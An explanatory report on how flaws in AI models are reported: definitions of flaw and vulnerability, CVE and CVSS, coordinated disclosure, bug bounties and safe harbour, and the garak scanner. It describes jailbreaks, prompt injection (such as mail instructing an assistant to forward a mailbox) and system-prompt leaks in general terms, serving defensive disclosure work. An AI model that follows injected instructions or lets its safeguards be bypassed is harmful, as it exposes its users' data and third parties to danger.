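# Reporting vulnerabilities in AI models: scanners, human contributors, severity ratings and disclosure

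## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI model, and how software flaws are reported

Vulnerability reporting is the practice of telling a product's maker about a security weakness so they can fix it before somebody exploits it. Over more than thirty years, software companies and independent researchers have developed private channels for reports, a public numbering system, a severity score and customs about how long a finder should keep a flaw secret. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now receive reports about models that give dangerous instructions, leak data, or follow a stranger's instructions instead of their user's, and they have adopted much of the software industry's process. How well that process suits AI models depends largely on where the fault lies and on what people mean by "vulnerability".

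### The model and the application around it

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights, and then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. No programmer writes the rules by which it answers, so a bad answer usually can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Developers add safeguards to keep the model from giving harmful help. They train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how customers use it.

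Most people use an AI model through an application, which is ordinary software built around the model. The application includes a chat window, a store of past conversations, standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt), and often tools that let the model search files, send email or run code. A failure can begin in the model or in the surrounding software, and the fix depends on where it began.

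A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and it is a failure of the model. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports among makers, described two jailbreaks in a notice titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. The notice reported that one of them worked on the services of eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with almost the same wording each time. The attacker didn't need a bug in any company's chat window or database.

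Plain coding mistakes in AI tools are at the other extreme. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* lists a path traversal bug in DB-GPT, a tool for working with databases through a language model. A path traversal bug lets an outsider get files that are not in the folder the program should serve. The mistake would be the same in a product without AI. Programmers have known about this kind of bug for decades, and they can find the faulty line and correct it.

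Prompt injection falls in between. The attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, an assistant that summarises incoming mail might open a message that tells it to forward the whole mailbox to someone else. Majumdar also lists a prompt injection that let an attacker run commands on the machine behind GPT Academic, an interface for reading and writing papers. That failure came partly from the application, whose designers let the model's output reach the command line, and partly from the model itself. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* explains that a model treats all instructions as legitimate and often cannot tell which are malicious.

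Flaws in the software around a model may well be more common than flaws in the model itself. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record that its working group on AI found most issues in applications of AI models and fewer in the models themselves. The existing process for reporting software flaws needs little change to handle those in applications.

### From private report to publication

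Suppose a small firm sells an invoicing program that its customers install on their own servers, and a security researcher finds that any logged-in user can open every invoice, including other people's. If she posts this online the same evening, thieves can use it before the firm has a fix. If she tells nobody, an attacker may find it too. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which she first tells the firm privately, then publishes once there is a fix or an agreed time has passed. The period between telling the firm and publishing is called the embargo.

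She first looks for the firm's vulnerability disclosure policy, a public page listing what outsiders may test, what they must not do and where to send reports. Much of the current advice on such policies is in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. Her report contains a summary, an estimate of the impact and a proof of concept, which is the smallest demonstration that the bug is real. For this she needs only one invoice from a second test account, and copying the whole archive would break most policies. CISA and its partners suggest that the firm reply within a set time, such as two to three business days, and that its policy promise not to take legal action against people who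 test in good faith.

The firm's staff then triage the report. They repeat her steps, confirm that the bug exists and puts users at risk, and decide how soon to deal with it.

Once they have confirmed the bug, it needs an identifier. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public system of identifiers for known software vulnerabilities. The program authorises organisations, many of them software makers, to assign the numbers. Each number consists of a year and a serial number, and it helps the firm, its customers and the makers of security tools know they are discussing the same bug. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means that a secret gets out, data changes without permission, or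 a service stops working. The invoice bug damages confidentiality, so it qualifies. The firm can reserve a number now and leave the record empty until publication.

A CVE number doesn't show how urgent a flaw is, as several speakers pointed out at a forum whose notes the CVE Program (2026) published. There are too many CVEs for anyone to treat them all as urgent. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer who tracks the catalogue, counted 48,171 in 2025 and forecast 70,135 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). So the firm also works out a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, which runs from 0 to 10 and is based on a fixed set of questions about how an attacker reaches the vulnerability and what damage follows. A bug that exposes data to any logged-in user, but lets nobody alter or delete it, might score around 7.

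The firm's engineers now write a patch, a small update that corrects the faulty code. They look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program and let the researcher check that the patch works. On the agreed day the firm publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions, the fixed version and the score, and names the researcher if she wishes. The CVE record should follow within 24 hours and must follow within 72. Customers still have to install the update, and CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) counts that deployment as a separate phase.

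The researcher in this story earned nothing, which is normal. A disclosure policy sets out how to report a vulnerability and what to expect afterward. A bug bounty adds payment for valid reports. The two often appear together, but CISA (2024) describes the bounty as an optional extra on the disclosure platform it runs for US federal agencies. Those agencies must publish a disclosure policy but don't have to pay for reports. A budget for rewards also doesn't provide the staff to respond to them. CERT/CC's *Coordinator* warns that bounties give researchers a reason to report but do not by themselves create the "internal plumbing" for a response.

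The finder of a flaw and the maker of the software sometimes need outside help. The faulty code may be in dozens of products, the maker may not answer, or the two may disagree about whether there is a problem. CERT/CC, which has coordinated such cases since 1988, lists large numbers of makers, supply chains and disputes among the reasons to bring in a coordinator. Its analysts review a report, work out who else has the same weakness, contact those makers and arrange a common publication date. They can also issue CVE numbers and publish vulnerability notes like the one on the two jailbreaks, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains. CERT/CC relies on the makers to write the patches.

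### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

Every step so far took for granted that the invoice bug was a vulnerability. With AI models people argue about that before anything else happens. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, the paper that introduced a shared reporting form for AI, define four terms:

- A **flaw** is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate a policy, stated or implied, on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system.
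- An **incident** is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.
- A **hazard** is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the word.
- A **vulnerability** is also a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Security professionals use the word, about software security threats.

The last two definitions differ only in the speaker's profession, which reflects current usage but is little help to someone who has to classify a report. The form makes a more practical distinction. The reporter answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, and whether someone with bad intent could use it. On that reading, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit on purpose. A health chatbot that sometimes gets a dose wrong is a hazard, because it can harm a patient without any attacker. If a patient takes the wrong dose and falls ill,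 that is an incident. An assistant that hands over its user's files when a web page instructs it to has a vulnerability, whether or not an attacker has noticed it.

These definitions work well enough on clear cases. Three awkward ones are more revealing.

Suppose a model that scores job applications gives the same CV a lower mark under a foreign-sounding name. Under the CVE definition this is not a vulnerability, because no secret has leaked, no data has changed and the service is still running. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) noted that many reports of bias fall outside the accepted definition for this reason, and proposed the word "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. Longpre and colleagues would also call the bias a flaw, and most likely a hazard, as long as the maker has a policy against discrimination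 or one can fairly be inferred. The two definitions can give different results if the maker has documented the bias. A limitation documented in advance is arguably neither unexpected nor out of scope, but it still allows discrimination. The policy-based definition seems better here, because under the other a maker could stop a bias from counting as a flaw by documenting it.

Bias is also hard to prove, because a single low mark isn't enough evidence. The reporter needs many comparisons from a fair sample, and Cattell and colleagues point out that a report of bias can itself rest on a biased sample.

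Whether leaking a system prompt counts as a vulnerability depends on the application. If someone gets a model to print a system prompt that its maker has already posted online, it is hard to name a policy that this violates. The CVE Program tells the organizations that assign its ID numbers that conditions without a security impact should not count as vulnerabilities, and revealing a public prompt has no such impact. But if another company builds a product on the same model and puts confidential business rules in its own prompt, the same behavior does damage. A report that names only the model therefore leaves out information the maker needs to assess the problem.

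The leaked text may not be genuine. When CERT/CC told the Chinese developer DeepSeek about the jailbreaks of April 2025, the company replied that the supposed system prompt in the example was a hallucination, meaning text the model had made up. According to its statement in CERT/CC's notice, DeepSeek accepted that there was a jailbreak but not a vulnerability in the system's architecture.

The last case is a jailbreak that produces only what anyone could find with a search engine. Under the FLARE-AI definitions, this is both a flaw and a vulnerability, however easy the answer is to find elsewhere, because the maker trained the model to refuse and a person deliberately got around the refusal. The CVE rules are less clear. They count the violation of a security policy as a security impact, but they also advise against counting a bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation, unless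 the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. A model's refusal training could fall on either side of that line. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and directs people to separate channels for them. CERT/CC, by contrast, published its notice, though it described the two jailbreaks as low in severity on their own.

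CERT/CC's approach usefully separates whether a vulnerability exists from how much it matters. A jailbreak that a finder tests on a harmless question may also work on a dangerous one, and a maker that rejects the report because it does not fit the definition of a vulnerability will not find out whether it does.

People who track AI flaws do not yet agree on what counts as a vulnerability. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is a public non-profit collection of reports on AI failures. In March 2026 it stopped creating entries of the type "vulnerability" because, according to Majumdar's announcement, the community had not yet settled on a definition. AVID now files new submissions as "reports", and the release that made this change added 277 of them. The CVE Program's AI working group had earlier surveyed members on which cases should get a CVE number, and the answers were "surprisingly mixed"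 (CVE Program, 2025).

NVIDIA has argued that AI models do not fit the scope of CVE, because most attacks exploit a model's expected behaviour. It allows that models someone has deliberately corrupted during training may be an exception, because the altered weights are a distinct thing to track. The CVE rules in force since 25 August 2026 forbid the organisations that assign CVE numbers from deciding solely by type of technology, such as artificial intelligence. They also recommend assigning a number when a case remains unclear after a good-faith effort to resolve it. These rules prevent a blanket refusal of cases involving AI, but they do not make a jailbreak a vulnerability or rule out NVIDIA's argument about expected behaviour.

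### Four differences from software bugs

Some of the disagreement is about words, and the rest comes from real differences between model failures and the invoice bug. Model failures are probabilistic, they often carry over to rival models, they often have no clean patch, and people judge them against a policy instead of a specification.

The invoice bug works every time, but a jailbreak may work only once in twenty attempts, because in most applications the model's output is partly random. Cattell and colleagues write that machine learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. If a jailbreak succeeds on 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a checker who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it work. An attacker who tries it fifty times has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. So a checker could reject a valid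 report in good faith. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that reports on model outputs include how often the bad output appears.

A failure rate is not always enough to judge a flaw, though. Users of a spam filter expect it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use to the filter's maker. Cattell and colleagues contrast this with outputs that a developer finds unacceptable even once. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of failure a report describes.

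Software flaws spread between products that share code. The CVE rules therefore give products with the same vulnerable code one shared number, while products without shared code should get separate ones. A maker who learns of a bug in a common library can check whether its own product uses that library. Model failures spread this way too, since many products run on the same model, but they also appear in models from competing companies with no known code in common. The jailbreak that worked on eight companies' services is an example. A strict reading of the CVE rules would suggest up to eight numbers for what was in practice one prompt. None of the companies could have discovered from its own code that it was exposed. It would have had to try the prompt, which someone first had to share with it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

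Deciding whom to notify was especially hard when CERT/CC issued a note on a weakness in all classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights. The people who devised the method had not deployed the systems, and CERT/CC had no easy way to tell which products contained such a model.

Correcting a line of code fixed the invoice bug. Cattell and colleagues observe that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or narrowing its intended use, and that none of these guarantees that a slightly different prompt won't cause the same failure. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats jailbreaks as a class of problem that nobody will ever fully solve. That may prove too pessimistic, but it fits present practice in the case of DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC, which promised continued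 improvement and named no fix. Many models also run only on their makers' servers, so outsiders cannot see which version they are using, and a failure may one day stop appearing.

Even some flaws that attackers exploit through language can be patched. In October 2026 GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and review code, fixed a prompt-injection weakness. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists it with an ordinary CVE number and the corrected versions, along with 18 other vulnerabilities under the same heading. GitLab could fix the weakness because it controls the software that assembles the prompt. An application maker can often block one route of attack without making the underlying model any harder to mislead.

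Policy also matters for software, where the definition of a vulnerability mentions violating "an explicit or implicit security policy". But anyone could tell without reading the invoicing firm's policy that strangers should not see the invoices. Whether a model has failed by explaining how to pick a lock depends on what its maker has decided to allow. A rival may allow it, and the maker may later change its policy, so the same answer would stop being a flaw even though the model had not changed. Longpre and Appel therefore want each report to name the policy that the flaw violates.

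That helps only if outsiders can apply the policy. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Facebook's moderation models, which enforce a long and intricate rulebook. An outsider may submit a report that looks damning but reveals no real flaw, and the company may dismiss a sound report on statistical grounds that nobody else can verify. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that seven vendors ruled some reports out of scope because the "attack" was the model behaving as expected. Each of these vendors both defined the expected behaviour and decided whether a report showed a departure from it.

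## Recruiting people to find flaws: scope, pay and legal protection

Each AI developer decides what counts as a flaw in its model, whose reports it will accept, what it will pay for them and whether it might sue the sender. These terms vary widely. For example, one company may pay tens of thousands of dollars to someone who gets weapons instructions out of its chatbot, while another may send only an automatic reply.

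### The terms a programme sets

Scope, the list of flaws a programme accepts, is the hardest term to write. HackerOne runs bounties for other organisations. Its guide for programme owners, *AI Bug Bounty*, divides AI findings into security and safety issues and classes leaks of the system prompt as security issues. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's AI assistant, normally pays nothing for such leaks. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI, set a price of $100 for them in its *Program Scope* but marked the category "N/A" for every model listed.

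OpenAI (2026) runs two public bounty programs. The Security Bug Bounty covers ordinary vulnerabilities. The Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers abuse and safety risks that don't meet the definition of a vulnerability. For example, it covers attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks another person's agent (a model that acts for its user by browsing or sending messages), provided the hijack works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes less reliable attacks, which can still be useful to an attacker who sends them to many people.

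A programme open to everyone brings in more reports to read. GitHub now has a public and a private bounty. Hale (2026) described the change in July in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Anthropic has kept its security bounty open, but it asks every finder for a working proof of concept and may close theoretical reports that come from scanners or AI.

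The argument for inviting people is stronger for jailbreaks that touch on weapons, because testers need dangerous questions to test with. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* takes applications through HackerOne. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), receive a set of harmful biological questions and get free access to a model with the company's latest safeguards. OpenAI (2026) also asks applicants to its Bio Bounty for their affiliation, experience and a signed NDA.

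OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) began as a limited campaign, with applications opening on 23 April and testing of that model ending on 27 July. Between those dates, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, from $25,000 to $50,000. Developers keep replacing their models, and someone who finds a flaw between limited campaigns has no open campaign to report it to. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) ask all developers to run programmes year-round instead of for one or two months. Rich Barton-Cooper works at the research non-profit MATS, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release. Both have found universal jailbreaks themselves or run teams that have.

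Contests are another way to recruit testers. The security company Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes to people who could jailbreak leading companies' models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

Some programmes pay nothing, including one Anthropic opened on HackerOne for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that anyone can submit without an NDA and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. They attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over its cyber capabilities. They also cite Anthropic's earlier argument that a finder with no legitimate, well-paid channel may sell a jailbreak on the black market. That argument applies equally to cyber jailbreaks, so it counts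 against leaving this programme unpaid.

### Who accepts jailbreaks

Most large developers keep jailbreaks out of their standing public bounties. Google's programme for AI products excludes them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and Meta does too, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, takes product bugs through HackerOne, but as xAI it directed jailbreaks and prompt injection to its safety team's email address. OpenAI has raised the top payment in its security bounty to $172,000 including bonuses, but that payment is for exceptional critical security findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

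| Programme | Entry | Pay | Jailbreaks accepted? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN | Open; identity check before payment | $500 to $15,000 | **Yes**, in many makers' models | 0DIN |
| Anthropic, biological bounty | By application; NDA | Up to $35,000 | **Yes**, if universal | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Open; no NDA | None | **Yes**, in Fable 5 | Anthropic; Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
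| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | By application; NDA | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | **Yes**, if universal | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Open | Paid | **No** | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty | Open | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | **No** | Pogorelec; OpenAI |
| Google, AI programme | Open | Up to $20,000 | **No**; feedback buttons in the product | SecurityWeek |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Open | $250 to $30,000 | **No**; separate option on its reporting portal | Microsoft |
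| Meta | – | – | **No** | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| SpaceXAI | Open | Paid | **No**; email to the safety team | xAI; Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

The companies' own terms for the two invited bounties mention only biology, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Either company may therefore not pay for a jailbreak that gives chemical weapons advice.

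The two authors also write that a researcher outside these bounties has nowhere safe to send such a jailbreak, but that claim is too strong in Anthropic's case. The company's security policy excludes jailbreaks from payment but gives an email address for them, and Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers an open form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Neither route pays a reward, and the form is useful only if someone acts on the reports.

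A company can also refer a finder to another company whose public bounties don't cover the flaw. Microsoft tells people who find a vulnerability in an OpenAI model to report it to OpenAI, but OpenAI's public bounties exclude jailbreaks. Someone who finds a jailbreak would have to apply to the Bio Bounty, which covers a single subject.

### 0DIN, a buyer that doesn't make the models

0DIN (0Day Investigative Network) pays for flaws in other companies' models, including widely used ones from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, so a finder can sell it a jailbreak that Google or Meta would not buy. It can afford this partly because the findings have a commercial use. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* advertises a scanner, a feed of test prompts and detection tools, all of which use contributors' submissions.

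0DIN's terms, last updated on 2 October 2026, set four pay bands: up to $500 for low severity, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. Staff set each reward at their discretion. The terms also give a minimum of $500, which is hard to reconcile with a lowest band of "up to" $500 or with the $100 price for a leaked system prompt.

0DIN pays near the bottom of its range for most jailbreaks. In June 2026, its scope list offered $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and reserved the maximum of $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. For Anthropic's models and several others, 0DIN won't buy jailbreaks that only produce information about illegal drugs. Even the $15,000 maximum is less than half of what Anthropic offers for one universal biological jailbreak. But 0DIN accepts many more kinds of flaw, including application bugs that let a prompt injection cause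 an unauthorised action, such as reading someone's data or running commands.

0DIN recommends that finders send a short abstract before the full report, listing the affected models and describing the finding in general terms. Within three business days, staff say whether the finding is in scope and give a likely bounty range, which is an estimate because they have not yet tested anything. The finder then chooses whether to send the details. As the previous section showed, people often disagree about whether something is a flaw at all, so an early decision on scope saves both sides work on reports that would not qualify.

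To be paid, contributors must give 0DIN government photo identification and a US tax form. Employees and contractors of Mozilla or of the affected company can't take part, nor can people under US sanctions. Contributors may stay anonymous to the public but not to 0DIN. Longpre and Appel recommend that developers let people report anonymously. A paying programme can hardly do this, since the law requires it to know whom it is paying.

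### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google has explained why it excludes jailbreaks at more length than the other companies. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. Two jailbreaks may be variants of one trick or separate flaws, so it is hard to apply a rule that rewards only the first reporter. A model may also have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, in which case nobody could fix them all.

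When Google opened its dedicated AI programme in October 2025, it argued in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) that users should report unsafe content with the feedback buttons inside the product. Those buttons record the context and the model version, which safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model over the long term.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fixes don't have to take long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried the buttons that let a user mark an answer as unsafe or as a harmful action, but the user gets no acknowledgement and no way to follow what happens next. Another option is a form for reporting illegal content, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Neither the buttons nor the form have room to describe the method behind a jailbreak,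 only the particular answer it produced. Reports sent by email can get just as little response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given chemical weapons guidance, and received only an automated reply.

Google's point about the user's own session holds when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when the chatbot gives weapons advice, because the people at risk are outside the conversation. The invited bounties also show that a company can pay for jailbreaks without paying for an unlimited supply. In the GPT-5.5 round, one prompt had to get answers to all five of OpenAI's biology questions, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. That test gives a clear result and removes most of the trivial cases, although it doesn't settle which of two similar prompts counts as new.

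The argument about metadata is better, but a company can get metadata without a feedback button. Microsoft asks bounty hunters to type a short command that displays the conversation's ID and to include that ID in their report. Google could ask for the same, and it has not ruled out a change. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

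Google and Microsoft still cover many attacks that begin with a malicious prompt. Google pays up to $20,000 when an attack changes a victim's account or data in one of its main products, and Microsoft excludes prompt injections only when they have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Both companies consider whether an attack harms someone other than the attacker, and their definition of harm is close to the one in the CVE rules.

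### Who takes part and what they earn

Google has published the best figures on results. In the first year of its AI bounties, it received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Brown and Jaycox call this similar to the rate across Google's other programmes. Some of the other reports were also correct. Many researchers reported problems outside the scope, especially jailbreaks, and staff could not reproduce some reports that came with clear video evidence.

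Google (2025) later updated the count to over 150 reports and $55,000 in rewards, or roughly $370 per report. Its hacking events paid far more per report. One on language model products brought in 35 reports and paid $87,000, about $2,500 each. An invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 brought in more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000, about $5,700 each, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Part of the difference is skill, since Google chose the guests at these events. It may also have offered higher rewards. By any of Google's totals, most of the money went to people at a few events. The totals conflict, though, because six months after the Tokyo event Google put its overall AI payments at "over $430,000", which is less than those three sums combined.

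Companies typically pay much less than the maximum they advertise. A few days after OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty opened, DIGIT found that it had rewarded two reports, with an average payment of $500. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 417 findings, and its payments over the previous three months averaged about $591. OpenAI has since raised its rewards, but the top figure of $172,000 is a poor guide to what most contributors will get.

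A few people submit many of the reports at 0DIN. The most prolific contributor on its leaderboard has 157 submissions, the next has 89 and the fifth has 43. The highest "quality ratio" is 75%. 0DIN doesn't define the term there, but if it means the share of submissions that staff accepted, even the most reliable contributor had a quarter of their reports rejected. Contributors choose whether to publish their statistics, so the leaderboard doesn't reliably show how everyone else performs.

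Developers also commission testers directly. OpenAI selects people for a "red team" network to attack its models, and some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Others decline to join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes, on its programme page, how many applicants it has accepted or how many universal jailbreaks it has paid for, so outsiders can't tell whether a bounty has few winners because the safeguards are strong or because good testers stayed away.

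### The legal risk, and safe harbour

The researcher with the invoice bug could test it on her own second account without touching anyone else's data. But someone testing a model's refusals has to ask for things the usage policy forbids, and the developer's monitoring system may not be able to distinguish those requests from abuse.

The most immediate danger for researchers is losing their accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A ban also ends the research, because outsiders can't test a closed model without access to it.

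Researchers also risk being sued. Terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", and Cohen and Sherrets warn in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that broad readings of these clauses can deter people from looking for serious flaws. Sending a model thousands of prompts to measure a failure rate could easily count as automatic data collection. Researchers in the United States also face the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under that law, but Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so a company could still sue.

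*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper with 34 authors from computer science, law and other fields, proposed that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to act against good-faith testers. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the developer publishes rules of engagement and commits to taking no legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke them. Researchers don't have to prove good intentions. The paper supplies legal wording for companies to copy and recommends "flaw bounties" that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security.

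That last recommendation also matters for legal protection. Companies usually write a safe harbour into their policy on security vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that if the same policy excludes jailbreaks, a person who tests for them may have no protection. Someone who finds an excluded type of flaw can therefore miss out on legal protection as well as a reward.

HackerOne has turned much of the proposal into a standard that its customers can adopt. The Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026), published in January 2026, lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations behind it. Companies that adopt the standard treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support a researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The standard covers only systems that the company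 owns or controls, so a researcher who has a shop's permission to test its chatbot may still be breaking the rules of the underlying model's developer.

New programmes on HackerOne get its older safe harbour for security research by default, but the one for AI applies only if the programme's owner switches it on. HackerOne says that doing so doesn't change the programme's scope.

Developers' own promises of legal protection vary. In 2024 OpenAI extended safe harbour to research on "model issues" under its security bounty policy, although it paid nothing for most of them. In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in good faith. Anthropic decides in its "sole determination" who has acted in good faith, and the promise does not mention account bans. HackerOne advises that a company should not decide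 the question of good faith alone, and that both sides should look to common standards if they can't agree. HackerOne is right about this, because a researcher who has just embarrassed a company has good reason to want someone else to judge.

These promises might also shield bad actors. Someone caught after spending a month trying to get weapons instructions out of a model could claim to be a researcher. HackerOne addresses this by making protection depend on conduct. Good-faith research has to avoid harm to people and use its results mainly to make systems safer, so research for purposes such as extortion doesn't qualify. A company can't withdraw safe harbour afterwards because of a disagreement, but the protection never applied if there is clear evidence of bad faith. The promise also binds only the company that makes it, so prosecutors can still act.

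This protects researchers better against lawsuits than against account suspension. A company can wait for evidence before it sues, but its monitoring staff have to decide right away whether to suspend a suspicious user, possibly weeks before any report arrives. If they promised never to suspend researchers, malicious users could also keep their access during that time. Existing programmes partly solve this by having testers identify themselves in advance. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to register with their HackerOne email address, and Microsoft asks them to put a set string of letters in the account name where they can. The drawback is that researchers have to make themselves known to the company they are testing, and for invitation-only bounties they also need its approval.

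Another rule written for software needs to change before it can protect people who test AI models. Under Anthropic's policy, as under most, researchers may exploit a vulnerability only as far as needed to prove it exists. One invoice was enough to prove the invoice bug. But a jailbreak is universal only if it works on many harmful requests, so the finder has to collect many harmful answers to prove it. Anthropic's biological bounty avoids this problem by giving participants a fixed set of questions and permission to ask them. A researcher outside the programme has no such list and has to guess how many harmful answers will count as proof and how many will look like misuse.

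## Running automated scanners, and turning people's findings into tests

When a person finds a new jailbreak, they have shown that it works on one model at one time. The maker may release another model a month later, and a competitor's model may have the same weakness, so somebody has to try the prompt again on each one. Doing this by hand is impractical with hundreds of known attacks, so people use scanners, which are programs that send a model prepared inputs, check the replies and count the failures. Scanners test for known weaknesses with little effort, but their counts are less reliable than they look, mainly because it is hard to judge automatically whether a reply is a failure.

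### How garak works

The main open-source scanner is garak, which NVIDIA maintains. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues introduced it in *garak* (2024) as a tool for security staff who don't know machine learning. It is free, and it has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. A probe is a set of test inputs for one kind of weakness, such as data leakage, prompt injection or a family of jailbreaks. A scan has five steps:

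1. The user names a target, and garak connects to it through a generator, a piece of code that passes prompts to the target and collects its replies. The target can be a model on the user's own computer, a company's model on the internet, or a whole application with filters and tools.
2. The user chooses some probes or lets garak run all the active ones. An optional "buff" changes the prompts before garak sends them, for example by paraphrasing or translating them.
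3. garak sends each prompt several times, five by default, because a model's replies vary.
4. Detectors check every reply for the failure that the probe is looking for. Each probe has its own list of suitable detectors. Most detectors look for certain words or patterns, and some use a second model as a judge. A reply that counts as a failure is a "hit".
5. garak works out a rate for each pair of probe and detector. It writes every prompt, reply and result to a report file, lists the hits in a separate hit log, and summarises the scan on a web page.

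garak's *Reading the results* goes through a small scan from 2023, in which a profanity probe collected 20 replies from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One keyword detector found nothing wrong with any of them. Another, which looked for insults about mental disability, flagged three. garak therefore printed a pass for the first detector and a fail for the second, with a failure rate of 15%, although both had read the same 20 replies.

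garak doesn't check outputs against the policy of the company that made the model, so it reports swearing as a "fail" even if the company allows it. Somebody still has to compare the failures with the policy before calling them flaws.

garak can turn its hits into AVID reports, according to garak's *Reporting hits*. DefectDojo, a program that many security teams use to track software vulnerabilities, can import the hit log. According to DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, it merges all hits with the same probe, target and detector into one finding and bases the severity on the detector's score. A detector's mistake can therefore end up in the same queue as confirmed software bugs.

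### How much a hit rate shows

A rate from a small sample is only an estimate. According to garak's *Reporting*, the scanner adds a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true rate) to results with at least 30 samples.

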